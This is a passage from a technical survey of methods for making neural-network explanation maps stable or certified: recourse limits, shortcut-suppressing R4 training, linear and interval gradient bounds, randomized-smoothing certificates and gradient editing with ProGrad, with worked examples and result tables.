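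Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, and they ask whether robustness trades off against fidelity. Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad generally improved both. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups measured different things. On the digits and CIFAR-10, Kiourti and colleagues calculated fidelity by replacing half of the input features with baseline values, which is a far larger change than a certificate with a small ε covers.

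### Explanations that tell people what to change

A person refused a loan may care less about a description of the network than about recourse, meaning a change they could make to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an explanation method recourse sensitive if its map points towards a sufficient improvement whenever one is within the person's reach. They prove that, for some continuous models, no method can both be recourse sensitive and vary continuously with the input.

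Their proof uses a function that is flat in the middle and higher on both sides. Suppose a model scores applicants on one feature x and approves those who score zero or more. The score is −1 for |x| < 0.75, 1 for |x| > 0.875, and linear in between. Applicants can change x by up to 1, so those between 0.25 and 0.75 can be approved only by raising x, and those between −0.75 and −0.25 only by lowering it. A continuous explanation that points both groups the right way must be zero for some applicant between them, who gets no direction even though changing x could have led to approval.

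The theorem's conditions are mild, and most of them hold in the settings that Wicker and colleagues consider:

| Condition | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|
| The benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change | Yes, if the person wants approval or a higher score |
| Some output is unsatisfactory and another would be good enough | Yes, for a refused application |
| People can change any features, a limited number of them, or only move in certain directions | Usually |
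| The possible inputs include a permitted straight line longer than the person's reach | Yes for features such as income, but not if every changeable feature has only two values |
| The model can be any continuous function | Partly: a ReLU network can represent the function above, but training may not produce it |
| A robust explanation varies continuously | No: a ReLU network's gradient can jump, and a certificate allows changes up to δ |

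Because of the last condition, the theorem doesn't contradict a certificate. Recourse sensitivity concerns only the direction of the map. In the example, a method could give −0.001 for x below zero and 0.001 otherwise. Its values would always point towards approval and never differ by more than 0.002, so it would satisfy any δ above that. But the direction reverses at zero, so a certificate based on cosine similarity would fail for any interval containing zero.

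The input gradient does worse than this method because it is zero for every applicant with |x| < 0.75. At x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1, the certificate holds with δ = 0, and the blank map correctly shows that small changes have no effect. The map is stable and truthful, but it doesn't show the applicant that raising x by about 0.31 would lead to approval.

Fokkema and colleagues also identify cases in which the conflict disappears. If the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only approved inputs, then pointing each person to the nearest approved input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but a network that is linear only within small intervals may not, so gradient-certified training doesn't generally avoid the conflict.

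When recourse and stability conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They suggest giving people a set of possible directions instead of a single one. For the applicant at x = 0, that set would include both raising and lowering x. Recourse in lending faces another obstacle, since *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that standard attribution methods can highlight features that give applicants no way to change the outcome.

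## Applying the bound only to features marked irrelevant

A stable and accurate map may show that a network relies on the wrong features. Pneumonia classifiers have used hospital tags on chest X-rays, and skin cancer classifiers have used bandages beside the lesion. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. If people can mark shortcuts in advance, a gradient bound can help train the network not to use them. Ghitu and colleagues adapted the interval bounds of Wicker and colleagues for this purpose.

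The marks form a mask m, a vector with one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 if it is relevant, or "core". People can draw masks by hand, and software can generate them if the shortcut is easy to recognise.

### From single points to a region

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a penalty known as "right for the right reasons", or R3. Training minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β‖θ‖².

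The second term penalises the derivatives of the marked features, and the third is weight decay. R3 penalises these derivatives only at the training inputs. Suppose the second feature is marked, a training input is (0.6, 0.2) and the score is x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.25). The derivative with respect to x₂ is zero at this input, so the gradient penalty is zero too. But the derivative is 10 once x₂ exceeds 0.25.

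*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows the same weakness with two-dimensional data whose second feature is irrelevant. The R3 penalty made the decision boundary nearly vertical at every training point, as intended, but the boundary still curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it, but could also weaken the network's use of core features.

The same paper proposes IBP-Ex, which penalises a guaranteed upper bound on the classification loss when only the marked features vary. This is prediction-certified training restricted to those features, and it produced nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

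Training on perturbed inputs can work poorly when many features are irrelevant. The paper shows this for a variant that averages the loss over random perturbations. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the target in the training data, while the only relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. A linear model trained this way gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D), which is only 0.1 when K = 10 and D = 90. The paper therefore combines perturbation methods with the R3 penalty, and this combination gave its best results.

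Ghitu and colleagues instead extend the R3 penalty itself from a point to a region. They call their objective "robustly right for the right reasons", or R4:

L(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε.

The mask appears twice because only marked features can change and only their derivatives are penalised. Gradient-certified training penalises the variation of every derivative, so a large derivative incurs no penalty if it is constant. R4 penalises the size of the marked features' derivatives, since an irrelevant feature should have a derivative of zero, and does not penalise those of core features.

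### Three ways to estimate the maximum

There is no known efficient way to find the exact maximum in R4, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it in three ways. They also give the operation counts below, which are per input. One unit is an ordinary forward and backward pass, and k is the number of samples or attack steps.

| Variant | Method | Relation to the true maximum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-R4 | Try k random changes to the marked features and keep the worst | Never above it | k |
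| Adv-R4 | Search for the worst change with k steps of projected gradient descent | Never above it | 2k |
| Cert-R4 | Bound the gradient over the interval [x − εm, x + εm] | Never below it | 2 |

With k = 10, the compute figures are 10, 20 and 2, so the only variant with a guarantee also needs the least compute. The figure for Cert-R4 matches the earlier count of matrix products but is half the paper's upper limit.

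The formulas for the three variants don't quite match the objective. R4 penalises the size of the gradient, but all three formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x. Cert-R4, for example, takes the end of each gradient interval that is further from the original derivative, exactly as in the untargeted test. The difference matters for a shortcut that the network uses linearly. Here are two scores at (0.6, 0.2) with ε = 0.1 and the second feature marked:

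| Score | Size of the marked derivative at x | Largest size in the region | Largest change from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.25) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first network relies heavily on the shortcut, but a penalty on change alone wouldn't target that reliance. The appendix doesn't make clear which version Ghitu and colleagues used for images. For text, it describes penalties on the gradients themselves, which fits the stated objective. The accuracy results don't show which version they used for images either, because a penalty on change can still reduce reliance on a shortcut indirectly, by shrinking weights around unstable neurons.

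Either of two small changes would remove the ambiguity. The first is to add the R3 term to the penalty on change, since the derivative's largest size is at most its size at x plus its largest change. The second is to penalise max(|ηᵢᴸ|, |ηᵢᵁ|), a guaranteed upper bound on the derivative's size, for each marked feature i, where ηᵢᴸ and ηᵢᵁ are the ends of the feature's gradient interval.

### What a small gradient guarantees

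Suppose training does keep the size of the marked gradient below some limit δ* throughout the region. (Unlike the fragility δ, δ* limits size.) Ghitu and colleagues want to conclude that changing the marked features can barely change the output. They use a second-order Taylor expansion and state that if the gradient is bounded by δ*, the Hessian is trivially bounded by δ* too.

That step is wrong. The earlier ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x), has a slope of at most 10, but its second derivative reaches 10,000. Fortunately, the conclusion doesn't need the Hessian. Adding up the slope along the line from x to x′ = x + m ⊙ ξ gives

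|f(x′) − f(x)| = |∫₀¹ (m ⊙ ∇f(x + t m ⊙ ξ)) · ξ dt| ≤ δ*‖ξ‖ ≤ δ*ε.

This is the mean value inequality. It also covers ReLU networks, whose kinks rule out a second-order expansion. The published limit, δ*ε(1 + ε/2), is larger, so it still holds, although its proof fails. Both limits apply when ε is the maximum Euclidean length of ξ. Cert-R4 lets each marked feature move by ε separately, so with n marked features the length can reach ε√n and the limit becomes δ*ε√n. For a patch of 25 pixels, the limit is 5δ*ε.

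The corrected argument also weakens the case for R4 over its predecessor. Ghitu and colleagues argue that IBP-Ex combined with R3 omits a higher-order contribution of δ*ε²/2. But IBP-Ex bounds the network's outputs over the whole interval, so its bounds already include contributions of every order.

A second argument concerns linear regression with n irrelevant features. The norm of their weights is said to be at most √n·τ/ε under IBP-Ex and at most τ under R4, where τ is defined as the largest change in the output. The R4 limit holds only if τ is instead the size of the gradient. For example, a single marked feature with weight 1 that can move by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1, but the norm of the marked weights is 1. The two limits therefore aren't comparable, and the case for R4 has to rest on experiments.

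### Shortcut-learning results

Decoy MNIST adds a small grey patch to a corner of each digit image. The patch's shade matches the label in the training set but is unrelated to it in the test set. Decoy DERM does the same to skin-lesion images with a coloured patch. The plant data are leaf images whose backgrounds can reveal the class. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half the benign lesions appear with colourful patches.

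Ghitu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group of test images the network classifies least accurately. The groups in ISIC, for instance, depend on the diagnosis and whether a patch is present. Smooth-R3 is R3 with SmoothGrad in place of the plain gradient. The figures are percentages with standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Plant | ISIC |
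|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.39 ± 1.7 | 48.39 ± 0.0 | 52.53 ± 10.0 | 51.66 ± 3.1 |
| R3 | 85.43 ± 5.9 | 68.32 ± 8.8 | 64.80 ± 20.6 | 63.00 ± 4.1 |
| Smooth-R3 | 85.28 ± 1.9 | 70.78 ± 7.1 | 61.86 ± 24.5 | 64.59 ± 10.5 |
| IBP-Ex + R3 | 88.05 ± 1.9 | 70.13 ± 5.6 | 75.97 ± 5.1 | 70.91 ± 2.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.92 ± 1.4 | 69.47 ± 0.4 | 66.45 ± 29.2 | 78.15 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.51 ± 1.2 | 70.47 ± 1.3 | 79.20 ± 5.7 | 66.65 ± 1.9 |
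| Cert-R4 | 94.70 ± 0.4 | 78.11 ± 4.9 | 82.25 ± 1.1 | 71.52 ± 9.2 |

The clearest result is on Decoy MNIST, where Cert-R4 cut the worst group's error rate from about 12% to 5%. Cert-R4 also did best on Decoy DERM and Plant, with about a quarter fewer errors than the best non-R4 method. On ISIC it was only 0.6 points ahead of IBP-Ex with R3, far less than its standard deviation, and random sampling did better. But random sampling was unreliable elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 29 points on Plant. Someone choosing a variant for a new dataset would therefore need to test several.

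Unlike the networks in the 2022 experiments, the Cert-R4 networks were more accurate than networks with standard training. Average accuracy across groups rose from 64% to 97% on Decoy MNIST and from 82% to 85% on ISIC. Networks that rely on the shortcut score worse on these tests, so the gains don't show that gradient bounds no longer reduce accuracy. On data where the shortcut still works, removing a network's reliance on it could lower accuracy.

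Ghitu and colleagues also computed the average width of the gradient interval for the marked features:

| Dataset | Standard training | Lowest among R3, Smooth-R3, IBP-Ex and IBP-Ex + R3 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 497 | 3.43 | 0.93 |
| Decoy DERM | 6,742 | 2,892 | 1.30 |
| Plant | 4,011 | 1,105 | 89.4 |
| ISIC | 0.423 | 0.0017 | 0.901 |

On Decoy MNIST, most of the reduction from 497 to 0.93 doesn't require a certified penalty, since R3 alone reached 4.35. On ISIC, Cert-R4 made the marked features' gradient intervals twice as wide as standard training did, yet its worst-group accuracy was 20 points higher. R3's intervals for the marked features were by far the narrowest, but its average accuracy was almost ten points below standard training's. Its intervals for the core features were just as narrow, and Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had learned poorly from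 every part of the image. A narrow interval for the marked features therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to use the right ones.

R4 also does not guarantee a stable map for the core features. On Decoy MNIST, the intervals for these features had an average width of 39.4 with Cert-R4, compared with 6.4 for IBP-Ex with R3, so the newer method gave a weaker certificate for the digit itself. On Decoy DERM and Plant, however, Cert-R4 had the narrowest intervals for core features too.

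### Larger networks

Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for the two largest networks, ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, explaining that interval bound propagation scales poorly to such architectures. Even on smaller networks, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when they added or removed layers, so the method may need retuning for a new architecture. The intervals stayed narrow throughout, which suggests that the penalty had become too strong for those networks to learn the task well.

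The other two variants did run on the large networks. Salient ImageNet has masks for known shortcuts in photographs, and the test scores the network's sensitivity to core features relative to its sensitivity to those shortcuts. Adv-R4 raised the score from 48.5 to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy, while Smooth-R3 reached 53.4.

For Decoy IMDB, Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" in front of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. Since words can't change by a small ε, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 replace marked words with others from a list of known shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with standard training, 69% with Smooth-R3 (standard deviation 25 points) and 83% with Adv-R4 (standard deviation 12 points).

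### Missing and inaccurate masks

Masks take a lot of work to produce, so Ghitu and colleagues tested training with fewer of them. When they reduced the training data and masks together, Cert-R4 lost less than 10% accuracy on both decoy image datasets. When they removed only masks from Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy held steady until no masks were left, while that of R3 and IBP-Ex fell quickly.

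That second comparison is less fair than it looks, because Ghitu and colleagues lowered the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they varied the two separately in another test on Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of four other methods, including Adv-R4, depended on the weight decay but not on the share of masks. R3 and IBP-Ex may therefore have deteriorated because their weight decay was reduced. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, so the reduction did not affect it.

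Ghitu and colleagues also corrupted the masks in four ways. Enlarging them harmed R4 the most, because an enlarged mask suppresses core features. Shifting or misplacing a mask also lowered accuracy, but shrinking it had little effect. R3 and IBP-Ex declined at almost the same rate under every type of corruption, and did slightly better than Cert-R4 with enlarged masks. They advise practitioners to prioritize mask quality over quantity.

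These results suggest that annotators who are unsure of a boundary should mark too little as irrelevant rather than too much. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) reports a compatible finding for bounding boxes that instead mark the objects a model should use. The models learned to focus on the objects even though the boxes also contained some background. Leaving background inside such a box is like making a mask of irrelevant features too small.

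Unmarked shortcuts are a harder problem. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that if the data contain several shortcuts, suppressing some can make a network rely more on the rest.

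## Other ways to obtain stable or certified explanations

Gradient-certified training requires control over the network's training, and its interval bounds become too wide in deep networks. Classifiers that are already trained or very large therefore need a different method. One option is to compute tighter bounds on the same input gradient. Another is to average the explanation map over many noisy copies of the input, because the averaged map can be certified even for a large network. Other methods correct the gradient at chosen inputs, or make it more stable without certifying it.

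### Linear bounds instead of intervals

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the input, which interval arithmetic discards. It encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input and computes numerical limits only at the end. In the earlier example of ten stacked layers, the linear bounds use the product of the weight matrices, so contributions that cancel in the network also cancel in the bounds. An input change of 0.1 then gives the tenth layer a radius of 0.1 instead of 3.2, and the bounds show that the neuron interval arithmetic wrongly counted as unstable stays on.

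Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extend this to the backward pass. At an unstable neuron, the backward pass multiplies the signal J from the later layers by a derivative between 0 and 1. Suppose J lies in [L, U], where L is negative and U positive. The product is then at least min(J, 0) and at most max(J, 0), and two straight lines enclose it:

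(L·U − L·J)/(U − L) ≤ product ≤ (U·J − L·U)/(U − L).

When J ranges over [−1.5, 1.5], these lines are always 1.5 apart, while an interval bounds the product only to [−1.5, 1.5], a gap of 3. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. The lines also depend on J, so terms can still cancel later in the calculation.

If time allows, branch-and-bound tightens the bound. It picks an unstable neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, so the neuron's derivative is known in each. It keeps splitting the cases with the loosest bounds until time runs out, then returns the loosest bound among the remaining cases.

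The calculation gives a lower and an upper limit for each derivative, which can go straight into the targeted and untargeted tests. Most of the published results, however, are for the local Lipschitz constant, here the largest possible sum of the absolute derivatives within an input interval. It measures the size of the gradient, not its variation, but for a given network a smaller value still means a tighter bound. These are averages over 100 test images for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

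| Network | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, fully connected | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST, four layers, convolutional | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers, convolutional | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | not run |
| TinyImageNet, six layers, convolutional | 714,189 | 25,096 | not run |

RecurJac, an earlier method for bounding derivatives layer by layer, uses intervals when a signal can have either sign. Replacing those intervals with sloped linear bounds roughly halved the derivative bound for the MNIST convolutional network and lowered it 28-fold for TinyImageNet. A further minute of branch-and-bound tightened the bound substantially for the fully connected network but hardly at all for the convolutional one. The TinyImageNet calculation took 137 seconds per image, which is acceptable for an audit but far too slow for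 use during training.

Even the improved bounds may be very loose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a limit of about a million allows their derivatives to average more than 300. Exact methods can't handle a network of this size, so there is no exact value to compare the bounds with.

Splitting on neurons doesn't recover every lost correlation either. The earlier function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) always equals x₁ − x₂, but intervals put its derivative with respect to x₁ in [0, 2]. When Shi and colleagues split a neuron, they leave the limits for the other neurons unchanged, so the resulting cases still include the impossible one where both neurons are on, and the upper limit stays at 2.

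Sometimes only the sign of a derivative matters. On the Adult income data, Shi and colleagues varied one feature across its whole range, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the derivative of the high-income score was always positive. They proved that it was for 98 of 100 people when varying weekly working hours, and for 40 when varying age, compared with 32 for age using RecurJac. Such a proof is useful for certifying an explanation because it guarantees that a feature shown as counting in someone's favour does so across its whole range.

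Shi and colleagues analyse only networks that are already trained. De Palma and colleagues found intervals easier to train with than tighter bounds, so it is sensible to train with intervals and compute the final certificates with linear bounds. Any additional certificates would come only from the better bounds, since the network doesn't change.

### Exact solvers

LipMIP, an exact solver by Jordan and Dimakis, removes all the slack. It gives each unstable neuron a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and uses a mixed-integer optimiser to solve the whole problem. With 100 unstable neurons there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The optimiser can rule out most of them without trying them, but the running time still grows very quickly with the number of unstable neurons.

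Shi and colleagues ran LipMIP on small fully connected networks with 16 input features. With 32 neurons in each hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact value of 12.13 in 16 seconds, and the linear relaxation came within about 1% of it in 7 seconds. On wider networks, LipMIP did not finish within its 1,000-second limit, so the table shows the guaranteed value it had reached by then.

| Method | 64 neurons per layer | 128 neurons per layer |
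|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers' norms | 33.0 | 49.4 |
| LipMIP, stopped after 1,000 seconds | 102.6 | 456.9 |
| RecurJac | 20.3 | 47.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 17.5 | 35.7 |
| Linear relaxation with branch-and-bound | 16.3 | 28.7 |

At both widths, the exact solver had not finished, and its guarantee was worse than that of the crudest method, which multiplies one number per layer and takes almost no time. Exact solvers are therefore mainly useful for checking how loose the faster bounds are on very small networks.

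Testing exactly whether a ReLU network's gradient map stays constant around an input takes much less computation. A 2019 method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which Levine and colleagues describe, finds the Euclidean distance within which the map doesn't change at all. For example, in the network 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (0.6, 0.2), the first neuron's pre-activation is 0.1 and its weight vector has length √2, so the input has to move by at least 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07 to switch it off. Switching off the second neuron requires a move of at least 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. The smaller distance is the certified radius, and within it the map is always (3, −1).

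The same formula works in deeper networks if each neuron's weights are replaced by the gradient of its pre-activation at x. But a network with many thousands of neurons usually has one close to switching, so the radius is likely to be tiny. A switch also limits the radius even when it is harmless, for example when it changes the map by one part in a million.

### Smooth networks and smaller regions

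Some of the newest work on gradient bounds comes from control engineering. A control barrier function is a function whose value and gradient together prove that a system, such as a robot, can always be kept in a safe region. If the function is a neural network, the proof requires bounds on its input gradient over the whole region. To compute them, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the intervals in the backward pass of Wicker and colleagues with linear functions of the input.

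The difficulty is that the backward pass multiplies uncertain quantities together. If a is at least aᴸ and b is at least bᴸ, then (a − aᴸ)(b − bᴸ) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

ab ≥ aᴸb + abᴸ − aᴸbᴸ.

This is a McCormick relaxation. Its right-hand side is linear in a and b, so it can also stay linear in the input. For a and b in [1, 3], it gives ab ≥ a + b − 1, which is at least 1. This is the correct minimum of ab, whereas Lemma 1 of Wicker and colleagues gives −1.

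The gain depends on the activation function. For smooth functions such as tanh, which Vertovec and colleagues used in all their experiments, the derivative changes gradually, so a sloped line can follow it. An unstable ReLU's derivative jumps between 0 and 1, and their bounds for it are those two constants, as in the interval method. On a ReLU network, the main benefit would come from a tighter forward pass that leaves fewer neurons unstable.

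When the bounds over a region are inconclusive, Vertovec and colleagues split the region in two and try again. Verification took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while dReal, a solver that handles the non-linear conditions directly, needed about 11 and 30 minutes. They verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under three minutes, but dReal timed out on it.

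But another network with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions. Splitting the input suits problems with only a few features, such as the four that describe a pole balancing on a cart. It wouldn't suit an image, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

### Certifying an averaged map

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, computes an explanation map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Even if the original map changes abruptly as the input moves, the average changes gradually, and its rate of change has a known upper limit. The method needs no special training and does not use the network's internal calculations, so it works for networks of any size.

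Levine and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for saliency maps in 2019. Let h be any explanation method that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and let h̄ᵢ(x) be the average value of pixel i when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They prove that moving the input by a Euclidean distance ρ changes Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) by at most ρ/σ. At worst, one pixel falls by that amount while another rises by it, so pixel i stays at least as important as pixel j whenever

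Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(h̄ⱼ) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

This leads to a certificate for the overlap between the top K pixels before and after an attack. If the i-th largest and the (2K − i)-th largest values pass the test, at least i of the top K pixels remain in the top K. If fewer than i remained, at least K − i + 1 pixels from below rank K would have entered. Only K − i − 1 pixels rank between K and 2K − i, so at least one of them would have come from rank 2K − i or lower and overtaken one of the top i, which the test rules out.

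For example, suppose K = 10 and 2ρ/σ = 0.5. To certify that 8 of the 10 stay, we compare the 8th and 12th largest values. If these are 0.80 and 0.60, Φ⁻¹ maps them to 0.84 and 0.25. The difference, 0.59, exceeds 0.5, so the certificate holds.

In practice, the average comes from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the 50 copies suggested for SmoothGrad give an error allowance of 0.395 per value at 95% confidence, and two values have to differ by about 0.79 before anything can be certified. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance to 0.031 but requires 8,192 backward passes per map.

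The guarantees for ordinary SmoothGrad maps were too weak to be useful. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful ones by setting the largest gradients in each noisy map to one and the rest to zero before averaging. Each pixel's final value is then the fraction of noisy copies of the input in which its gradient was among the largest. This probably helps because these fractions can spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, while most raw gradients are small compared with the largest.

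The permitted changes are small. Levine and colleagues certified ImageNet maps for ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads that change evenly over the image can move each value by only 0.00008, a fiftieth of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. For an image of that size, the corners of an input interval with ε = 0.01 are 3.9 away from the original image, more than a hundred times as far. But the smoothing certificate also covers a change of 0.03 to a single value, which lies outside that interval, so neither kind of certificate replaces the other.

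### Certificates for single pixels

An overlap of 80% doesn't tell a radiologist which pixels can be trusted. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* therefore certifies each pixel separately. For every noisy copy of the image, the method labels a chosen percentage of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If one label applies to a pixel in more than a share τ of the copies, that pixel is certified within the Euclidean radius

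R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

Otherwise the map shows the pixel as undecided. The main experiments used 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, with σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give R = 0.10.

The published theorem is slightly too strong. Only a certified pixel's majority label is sure to stay the same within R, whereas the theorem guarantees an identical output. A pixel that ranks as important in 76% of the copies can drop to 51% at the edge of the radius. Repeating the calculation there could leave the pixel undecided, although its majority label would still be "important".

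The experiments covered twelve explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. On ResNet-18, almost no pixels of the plain input gradient could be certified. The two best methods were RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network by rules that preserve its total.

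The poor result for the plain gradient is compatible with the useful certificates of Levine and colleagues, which also start from it, because the two guarantees have different requirements. A ranking needs only a gap between two averages, whereas a pixel certificate needs the same pixel to fall on the same side of the cut-off in most copies. If noise reshuffles the ranking, a pixel may land in the top half about half the time, and it then stays undecided however many copies one draws. The pixel certificates also allow a change more than three times as large.

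Another test joined four images of different classes into a grid and measured the share of pixels certified as important that fell in the correct quarter. RISE and LRP scored close to perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. The plain gradient also scored very well, but only on the few pixels it could certify.

On ResNet-18, computing the gradient at the last spatial layer and enlarging it to the size of the image reversed this pattern. The resulting maps were nearly constant and grid-like, with many certified pixels but a location score no better than chance. They were stable because they contained little information, which is a reason not to choose an explanation method by its certification rate alone.

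A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed map. If the software shows users the plain gradient, an attacker can still change what they see. The smoothed map describes the network's average behaviour under noise, which may differ from its behaviour at the actual input. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the weights.

### Maps that prove the prediction

All the certificates so far start from an input and limit how its map can change. In *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) start from the map and ask whether a network must classify an input in a certain way if the input has a certain gradient map. They call this property saliency-robustness and combine two network verifiers, Marabou and CROWN, to prove or disprove it. They report that the plain gradient is surprisingly effective as a certificate for the prediction on synthetic data and MNIST.

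An explanation can be stable without having this property. The earlier linear classifier x₁ − x₂ − 0.35 has a stable map, but the map is the same on both sides of the decision boundary, so it can't be used to infer the prediction. Differentiating the score of the predicted class instead would flip the map's signs for the negative class, and the map would then determine the prediction. The choice of which function to differentiate matters even more for this property than for stability.

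Saliency-robustness could help an auditor who wants a saliency map to count as evidence for a decision. It doesn't protect against an attack that changes the map without changing the decision, because several different maps may all prove the same class.

### Correcting the gradient at chosen inputs

ProGrad, the method in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, can correct a trained network's explanations for a known set of inputs. It changes the network's weights so that the gradient at each of these inputs satisfies given linear constraints, while keeping the change as small as it can.

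This problem is NP-hard in general, because the gradient contains products of weights and depends on which neurons are on. ProGrad simplifies it by requiring every neuron in the edited part to keep a fixed on or off state at each listed input and, in the basic version, by changing only one layer's weights and the biases. The gradient is then a linear function of the weights that can change, and a linear program finds the smallest suitable edit. However, ProGrad can miss solutions that require a neuron to switch state.

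In the running example, the network 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a derivative of −1 for the second feature at (0.6, 0.2). Suppose the derivative must not be negative. With both neurons on, it equals 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 are the two neurons' weights for that feature. The smallest total change is to raise w₁ to −0.5, which makes the derivative zero. The first neuron's pre-activation becomes 0.2, so the neuron is still on and the edit is valid. The edit also raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2, because the constraint does not fix the score.

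ProGrad's proof covers only the listed inputs. For example, suppose the requirement were a negative derivative for the second feature. The original network already meets it at (0.6, 0.2), so ProGrad would change nothing, even though the derivative is 1 at the nearby point (0.5, 0.3). The ProGrad paper leaves extending the method to whole regions for future work, so ProGrad doesn't yet protect against explanation attacks.

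Its advantage is that it scales to large networks, because the computation depends on the size of the edited layers and all but the last few can be frozen. In one example, noise caused a ResNet-152 to misclassify a stingray as a coral reef and reduced the cosine similarity between the Grad-CAM maps for the noisy and clean images to 0.35. The edit raised it to 1.00. Other experiments edited Integrated Gradients maps for the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In a published Llama 3 example, the edit aimed to match a larger model's explanation, and the edited model then also classified the sentence correctly.

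Heo and colleagues showed that retraining can hide a model's reliance on race and sex. A dishonest developer could likewise use ProGrad to impose a convenient map at the inputs a regulator plans to check. An auditor should therefore choose the test inputs after the developer has finalised the model, and check the gradient over regions around them.

### Steadier maps without a proof

Training methods without certificates can still make attacks harder, and some of them scale well. Levine and colleagues compared networks on MNIST under an attack that tries to push pixels out of the quarter ranked most important by the explanation. With standard training, 57.3% of those pixels stayed in the top quarter. Adversarial training for predictions raised this only to 58.5%, in line with the earlier evidence that making predictions robust doesn't make explanations robust. Adversarial training against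 attacks on the explanation itself raised it above 80%, though a stronger attack might reduce that figure.

In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen and colleagues present R2ET, a method that widens the gaps between the top features and the rest. According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, R2ET comes with proven bounds on thickness, a measure of ranking stability. To get a worst-case guarantee for a particular input, someone could compute a gradient interval after training and check that no other feature can overtake the top ones. Wide gaps would make this check easier to pass.

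Implicit curvature regularisation works without an added penalty, and it explains why Mehrpanah and colleagues got steadier ResNet-50 maps just by raising the learning rate. Simple arithmetic suggests how. If the loss near its minimum is λw²/2, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Then w converges to the minimum only if ηλ is below 2, so training with a high learning rate can't settle where the curvature λ is large.

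That argument concerns curvature in the weights, but it partly carries over to the input through the link described earlier between scaling the first layer's weights and scaling the input. Anyone already training a large network can try a higher learning rate with almost no extra effort, though the best rate for stability on one dataset may hurt accuracy on another.

### What is still missing

Surveys of explanation methods do not reliably show which certificates exist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify the methods by their mathematical assumptions and trace failures such as adversarial manipulation to those assumptions. But all except one of the works they review date from 2024 or earlier, so the survey omits the pixel certificates, the linear gradient bounds for tanh networks and ProGrad. None of their four search queries includes certification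 or verification.

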